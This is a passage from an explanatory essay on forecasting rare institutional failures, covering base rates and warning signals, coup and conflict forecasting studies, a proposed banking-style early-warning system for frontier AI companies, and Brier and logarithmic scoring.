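A forecaster who saw the signal but ignored structure would give every agency a 12% chance of failure, which is too low for the weak ones and four times too high for the strong ones. Relying on structure alone would mean treating all weak agencies alike, although some are eleven times as likely to fail as others. Using both also ranks agencies by risk more accurately, with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.70 for structure alone and 0.75 for the signal alone.

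### What the calculation assumes

The most doubtful assumption is that the signal is equally reliable in both groups. Weak agencies might have so many minor security problems that the signal appears in 30% of their quiet years, while strong agencies see it in only 2% of theirs. If it still came before 60% of failures in both groups, a weak agency's risk after the signal would be 7.7% and a strong agency's would be 13%, even though weak agencies fail eight times as often overall.

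Political forecasters have found that how much risk a signal indicates can depend on structural conditions. *Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2012) forecast crises up to three months ahead in 29 countries in the US Pacific Command's area. In its model of rebellion, the effect of hostile statements between government and opposition could vary with the number of ethnic groups excluded from power. Such statements rarely led to rebellion anywhere, but they were most likely to do so where one or two groups were excluded. The researchers reason that politics can settle disputes when no group is excluded, and that excluded groups find it hard to coordinate when there are many of them.

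Forecasters must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Two independent signals that each multiply the odds by six would raise a weak agency's risk from 4% to 20%, and then to 60%. If the second signal is only a news story about the first, the risk should stay at 20%. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, that most current AI risk models treat their inputs as independent without good reason. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45.

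A *Bayesian network* can represent these links as a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a table of probabilities. But an effect with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table covering 1,024 combinations, and experts would have to guess most of the entries. Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as attackers changing their methods in response to a new defence. A forecaster with little data may therefore do better with a few inputs that overlap as little as possible.

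The starting rates come from past failures, and AI could make them obsolete. If it tripled both rates, to 12% and 1.5%, the true risks after a signal would be 45% and 8.4%, but a forecaster using the old rates would report 20% and 2.9%. AI could also weaken the signal by making attempted break-ins so easy that they occur in 40% of quiet years. If both changes happened together, a weak agency's risk after a signal would be 17%, close to the old forecast of 20%, but its risk without a signal would be 8.3%, far above the old forecast of 1.8%. Forecasters therefore also need to check what happens to the agencies they didn't warn about.

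They can revise the starting rate as new failures arrive by treating the old rate as if it came from a certain number of past cases:

new rate = (old failures + new failures) / (old agency-years + new agency-years)

Suppose 12 of 100 weak agencies fail this year. If the forecaster counts the old 4% failure rate as 100 agency-years of experience, the new rate is 16/200, or 8%. If AI has changed conditions so much that the old rate should count as only 25 agency-years, the new rate is 13/125, or 10.4%. The right weight depends on how much the forecaster judges the world has changed, and the decline of the Task Force model after 2004 is a reason not to give old data too much weight.

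### When a warning is worth acting on

A probability becomes useful when someone compares it with the cost of acting. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent 60% of the $50 million loss from a failure. If the chance of failure is *p*, the expected benefit is $30 million × *p*, which exceeds the cost when *p* is above 1/30, or about 3.3%.

| | Chance of failure | Expected benefit | Worth $1 million? |
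|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agency, signal | 20% | $6 million | Yes |
| Weak agency, no signal | 1.8% | $0.55 million | No |
| Strong agency, signal | 2.9% | $0.88 million | No |
| Strong agency, no signal | 0.2% | $0.07 million | No |

The same signal therefore justifies the precaution at a weak agency but not at a strong one. If the weak agency couldn't see the signal, it should take the precaution every year, because its 4% risk is above the threshold, and it would gain $0.2 million a year on average. If it could see the signal, it would pay for the precaution only in the 12% of years when the signal appeared, and would gain $0.6 million a year on average. The signal is worth the difference, $0.4 million a year, to the weak agency and nothing to the strong one, which would skip the precaution either way.

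If the precaution costs only $0.5 million, the threshold falls to 1.7%. The weak agency should then take the precaution with or without a signal, and only the strong agency needs to watch for one. So it may be worth requiring every weak agency to take cheap precautions, such as practicing paying claims by hand once a year, but agencies should take expensive precautions only after a warning.

The strong agency's 2.9% risk is close to the 3.3% threshold, and a starting rate of 0.57% instead of 0.5% would change the decision. No forecaster could tell those two rates apart, so a range would be more honest. If strong agencies fail at somewhere between 0.2% and 1.5% a year, their risk after a signal is between 1.2% and 8.4%, and the evidence is not enough to decide whether to act. For weak agencies, any starting rate above 0.57% justifies the precaution, so experts who disagree about whether the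 rate is 2% or 10% can still agree to take it.

Agreement on a ranking can also be enough for some decisions. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and yet rank interventions in the same order. That ranking would help a government with a fixed budget choose among them. It would not show that even the best intervention was worth its cost, or that an AI system was safe enough to release. For decisions that depend on such thresholds, Jackson and colleagues suggest cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates, since most current models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong and so tend to underestimate the total risk.

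### Forecasting coups and revolts

Conflict researchers already use a combined design regularly. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014*, Beger, Dorff and Ward (2014) forecast when a national leader would gain or lose power outside the country's laws and conventions, through a coup, a rebellion, an assassination or mass protest. Their data included 45 such changes in about 26,000 country-months between March 2001 and March 2014.

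Their method, split-population duration regression, separates two questions. One equation estimates whether a country is at risk at all, mostly from conditions that differ between countries, such as income and repression. The other estimates when a change will come, from things that vary over time, such as protests and inflation. In simplified form:

chance this month = chance the country is at risk × chance of a change this month if it is

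If a country has an 80% chance of being at risk and, when at risk, a 1% monthly chance of a change, its overall chance of a change is 0.8% this month and 4.7% over six months. A burst of protest in Sweden hardly affects the forecast, because Sweden's chance of being at risk is close to zero.

The researchers built seven models, including ones based on protest, internal conflict and money, and an adaptation of the Task Force model. They averaged the forecasts, giving more weight to models whose predictions had been accurate and different from the others'. A model of unrest spreading from nearby countries got 68% of the weight and one of internal conflict got 29%. On later data the combined model had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.73 for the adapted Task Force model. But the test period contained only eight changes, so the gap could easily be luck. At the cut-off the researchers chose, the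 combined model caught about a quarter of changes, and about half its warnings came within six months of a change.

In May 2014 they gave the Political Instability Task Force, which had paid for the work, a list of the countries most at risk of irregular leadership change from April to September. The Thai army seized power on 22 May. Predictive Heuristics' *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (2014) reported that Thailand had been fourth on the list. A reader objected that the forecast had given Thailand only a 9% chance of irregular change, and so a 91% chance of none. Beger replied that 9% was 50 times the base rate, but he was comparing a six-month probability with a monthly rate. The average country's risk over six months was about 1%, so Thailand's was about nine times as high.

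The Thailand forecast was a useful success, but one coup isn't enough to tell whether 9% was the right figure. The whole list is a better test. In the version the researchers published that September, the top 20 countries ranged from Ukraine (28%), Bosnia and Herzegovina (19%) and Yemen (10%) down to Mali and Israel (2% each). These probabilities add up to 1.17, which is the expected number of irregular changes among the 20. Even if every figure was right, there was a 28% chance of no changes, so checking the probabilities would take many such lists.

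The public also could not check the forecast in advance, because the sponsor had not released the list when the coup happened. In the September version, Thailand was fifth, at 6%, and the accompanying text mentioned fighting in Libya in July. The model used data only up to March, but Thailand's constitutional court removed the prime minister on 7 May, the day before the researchers delivered the list to the sponsor. A government reader would therefore already have known that Thailand was in trouble, and the researchers wrote that the removal would count as an irregular change.

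The 2014 list was five weeks late, but later forecasts came out faster. In *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, Ward and Beger (2017) describe issuing a new six-month forecast every month in 2015, five days to two weeks into the period it covered.

Yemen was a harder case. It was third on the 2014 list, and that September rebels captured the capital and the prime minister resigned. President Hadi resigned in January 2015 and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. By then the forecasters had revised their models, and Yemen had fallen to 33rd. Predictive Heuristics' *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (2015) traced the drop to three changes. The team had added data from the 1990s, altered the models, and replaced some suspicious values for the share of Yemenis excluded from power. A computer had filled in the suspicious values for the years after 2010, when the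 original records ended. Yemen ranked near the top only if the team undid all three changes.

So the high ranking in 2014 depended partly on a figure that was probably wrong, and correcting it made the forecast worse. A forecaster who looked only at the outcome would have kept the original figure. The event data did respond to the crisis, as mass protests in August 2014 lifted Yemen to ninth in the September forecasts before it fell back. Even at 33rd, Yemen was in roughly the top fifth of the 150 to 160 countries covered, but it was on neither of the forecasters' two watch lists.

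### Joining event data to slow-moving conditions

Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari (2022), in *When the Levee Breaks*, combined structural and event data using a wider range of methods. They compared eight machine-learning and statistical techniques, and five ways of averaging them, on armed conflicts and on mostly unarmed ones such as mass protest campaigns. The structural data included population, income, democracy, religious and ethnic divisions, and human rights, and the event data were yearly counts for each country. They trained the models on 1995 to 2008 and tested them on later years.

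With both kinds of data, the best AUROC was 0.978 for armed conflict and 0.829 for unarmed conflict. The best earlier score for unarmed conflict was about 0.75. Some of the improvement came from the techniques, because methods built from decision trees did much better than logistic regression, the usual choice, even with the same data. The scores also include conflicts already under way, which are easier to predict. Armed conflicts were present in 15% of country-years, far above the rate at which new ones begin.

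The study included benchmark models that replaced the event counts with a record of whether each country had been in conflict the year before. The best models with event counts nearly matched the benchmark for armed conflict but fell clearly short of it for unarmed conflict. Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari acknowledge that the event counts may partly be another way of recording that a conflict has already begun.

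The model's forecasts for the 2011 Arab uprisings were mixed. Every country in the Middle East and North Africa with a predicted chance of conflict above 10% had a conflict, though some of these, such as the war in Iraq, had already begun. For unarmed conflict, the model gave Morocco 97.5% and Egypt 50.7%, and both had uprisings. But it gave Tunisia 0.3%, Bahrain 0.2%, Jordan 0.1% and Syria practically zero, and all four had uprisings too. It made no forecast for Libya or Yemen because data were missing. Forecasters of AI-enabled breakdown could also lack data, since a badly run agency may be the least likely to keep the records a model needs.

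Pinckney and RezaeeDaryakenari divide the causes of conflict into structural risks, political developments that build up over months or years, and triggers such as the self-immolation that set off Tunisia's uprising. They doubt that anyone will learn to predict the triggers.

### A warning system borrowed from banking

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, July 2026) proposes a Macro-Prudential Early Warning and Response System that would apply some of these ideas to AI companies. "Macro-prudential" rules deal with dangers that build up across a whole financial system rather than within one bank. Mehta's system covers the AI that developers use inside their own companies, which is often more capable than the AI they have released and faces fewer rules.

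It has two layers. In the first, company testers, outside researchers and government evaluators report dangerous findings to a government coordinator, who passes them to teams with plans agreed in advance. The second sets safety requirements for each AI model, using three measures. The main one is *effective compute-at-risk*:

compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute, measured in basic arithmetic operations. A is its autonomy, from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. R is its reach, the share of other systems and users it could affect, relative to the highest in the industry.

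In Mehta's worked example, a company uses a model as a research assistant for about 400 staff. C is 3 × 10²⁶, A is 0.70 and R is 0.15, so compute-at-risk is about 3.2 × 10²⁵. The company has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so A could be as high as 0.85 and R as high as 0.25. Those values give 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in the strictest tier (5 × 10²⁵ and above). Companies would therefore have a reason to disclose more.

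The next measure is *cumulative red-team hours*, the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the tester is not independent or has limited access.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
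| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so this model needs 412 more. The government institute could supply them in 412 hours with full access, but would need 1,030 hours with its current access. The last measure, an *alignment robustness score*, measures from 0 to 1 how consistently the model behaves safely under attack or in unfamiliar situations. The example model scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75. Together, these results would lead to limits on the model's network access, a ban on adding users or tools, and an independent evaluation.

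Normal requirements would depend on measures covering the past few weeks or quarters, so a company couldn't escape them by looking good on one day. But these measures can be slow to reflect a sudden change. If compute-at-risk was 2, 2 and 8 × 10²⁵ in the last three months, the average is 4 × 10²⁵, which is below the strictest tier even though the latest figure is well above it. Mehta therefore adds triggers that tighten controls at once if a model crosses a threshold, declared in advance, on a test of dangerous capabilities. Requirements would also rise across the industry when capability was growing unusually fast. Officials would use an index of that growth as a guide, much as bank regulators use the credit-to-GDP gap.

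Nobody has tested the system, and the paper's weights, tiers and minimum scores are illustrative. Mehta suggests that existing American agencies could run it, but they have no power to make companies report AI incidents. Mehta concedes that borrowing from banking might make the system look rigorous and so give false assurance. Banks have balance sheets that auditors can check and a central bank that can lend in a crisis, and AI has no equivalent of either.

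The formula measures A and R relative to the industry's highest values, so they would not change if every company doubled its models' autonomy and reach, and the total could understate a danger that was growing everywhere. R also measures how many systems a model could affect, but not whether they could manage without it. Two models with equal reach would get the same score even if the agencies using one could pay claims by hand and the agencies using the other could not. Structural evidence enters the forecast mainly through the coordinator, who would watch for weaknesses that companies share, such as a common cloud supplier or a trick that defeats several models' safeguards. A fuller forecast would add measures of the institutions that depend on those companies.

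Mehta proposes comparing response times with and without the system in exercises such as a simulated theft by an insider, which would show whether the system speeds up the response. To find out whether the measures give warning, researchers could score past internal deployments without knowing which ones later led to incidents, then check whether those that did had scored worse.

### Keeping score without a catastrophe

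AI forecasters can't check their models against past catastrophes, and Jackson and colleagues add that near misses are poorly documented. Forecasters can still test their models on the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose that in one year 400 attackers get a login at a benefits agency, 40 reach the payment system, four stop payments for a day, and none stops them for a month. A model used to predict the month-long failure should at least predict the other three numbers. If the last step were also ten times as rare as the one before, a month-long failure would happen about once every two and a half years. But the last step may depend on something the earlier ones don't test, such as whether the agency has usable backups.

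Experiments can also check single steps in a model. To test the assumption that AI raises a novice hacker's chance of success from 10% to 30%, researchers can give half of a group of novices access to the AI and compare the two halves' success rates. Workshop participants also wanted a trusted body to collect reports of near misses, and pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began because companies were reluctant to report directly to regulators.

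Forecasters should publish their predictions before the period they cover and state the exact event, the deadline, the data used and who will judge the result. Predictive Heuristics' *Taking stock of the risk of coups d'etat in 2017* (2017) appeared that January with coup forecasts for 161 countries, so readers could compare them with what happened in the rest of the year. A publisher may need to withhold details that would help attackers, but it could give those to a trusted body and still publish the probabilities.

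A scoring rule then turns the results into a number. The simplest is the *Brier score*:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters can expect the best score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% scores 0.16 on average, while 50% scores 0.25 and 0% scores 0.20.

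The Brier score is not very sensitive to differences between small probabilities, which matter greatly for catastrophes. If the event happens, a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.998 and one of 1% scores 0.980, though one was ten times the other. The *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better, at 6.9 and 4.6. It gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero for something that then happens, which discourages forecasters from calling a catastrophe impossible. Using both scores would show whether a good average Brier score depends on ignoring rare disasters.

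A score means little without a simple benchmark. For the 2,000 agencies in the first example, the benchmark could be a forecast that assigns every agency the overall failure rate of 2.25%.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Same rate for every agency | 0.0220 |
| Structure only | 0.0217 |
| Signal only | 0.0208 |
| Both | 0.0199 |

The combined forecast beats the benchmark by only about 9%, even though all its probabilities are correct. Most of the penalty comes from failures that neither kind of evidence could single out. Another benchmark should be a forecast that each agency will do as it did last year, since that kind of forecast was hard to beat with the conflict models.

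Forecasters also need to check *calibration*, which means whether events happen as often as forecast. In the example, 120 weak agencies get a 20% forecast, so about 24 should fail, and chance variation would usually leave the number between 15 and 33. If 45 failed, the probabilities would be too low. Checking whether the signal is equally reliable in both groups would take much longer, because strong agencies have only five failures a year. If the signal came before three of those five, the true share of failures it precedes could be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Until there are more cases, the forecaster should state that equal reliability is a guess.

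Workshop participants recommended a written list of a model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and how confident the forecasters are in it. They thought forecasters should revise the model whenever important new evidence appears, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. Each revision should have its own date and score, because overwriting old predictions can hide the bad ones. Running the old model alongside the new one also helps, because forecasters can then question a sudden gap between them, like Yemen's fall from third to 33rd, before a crisis comes.
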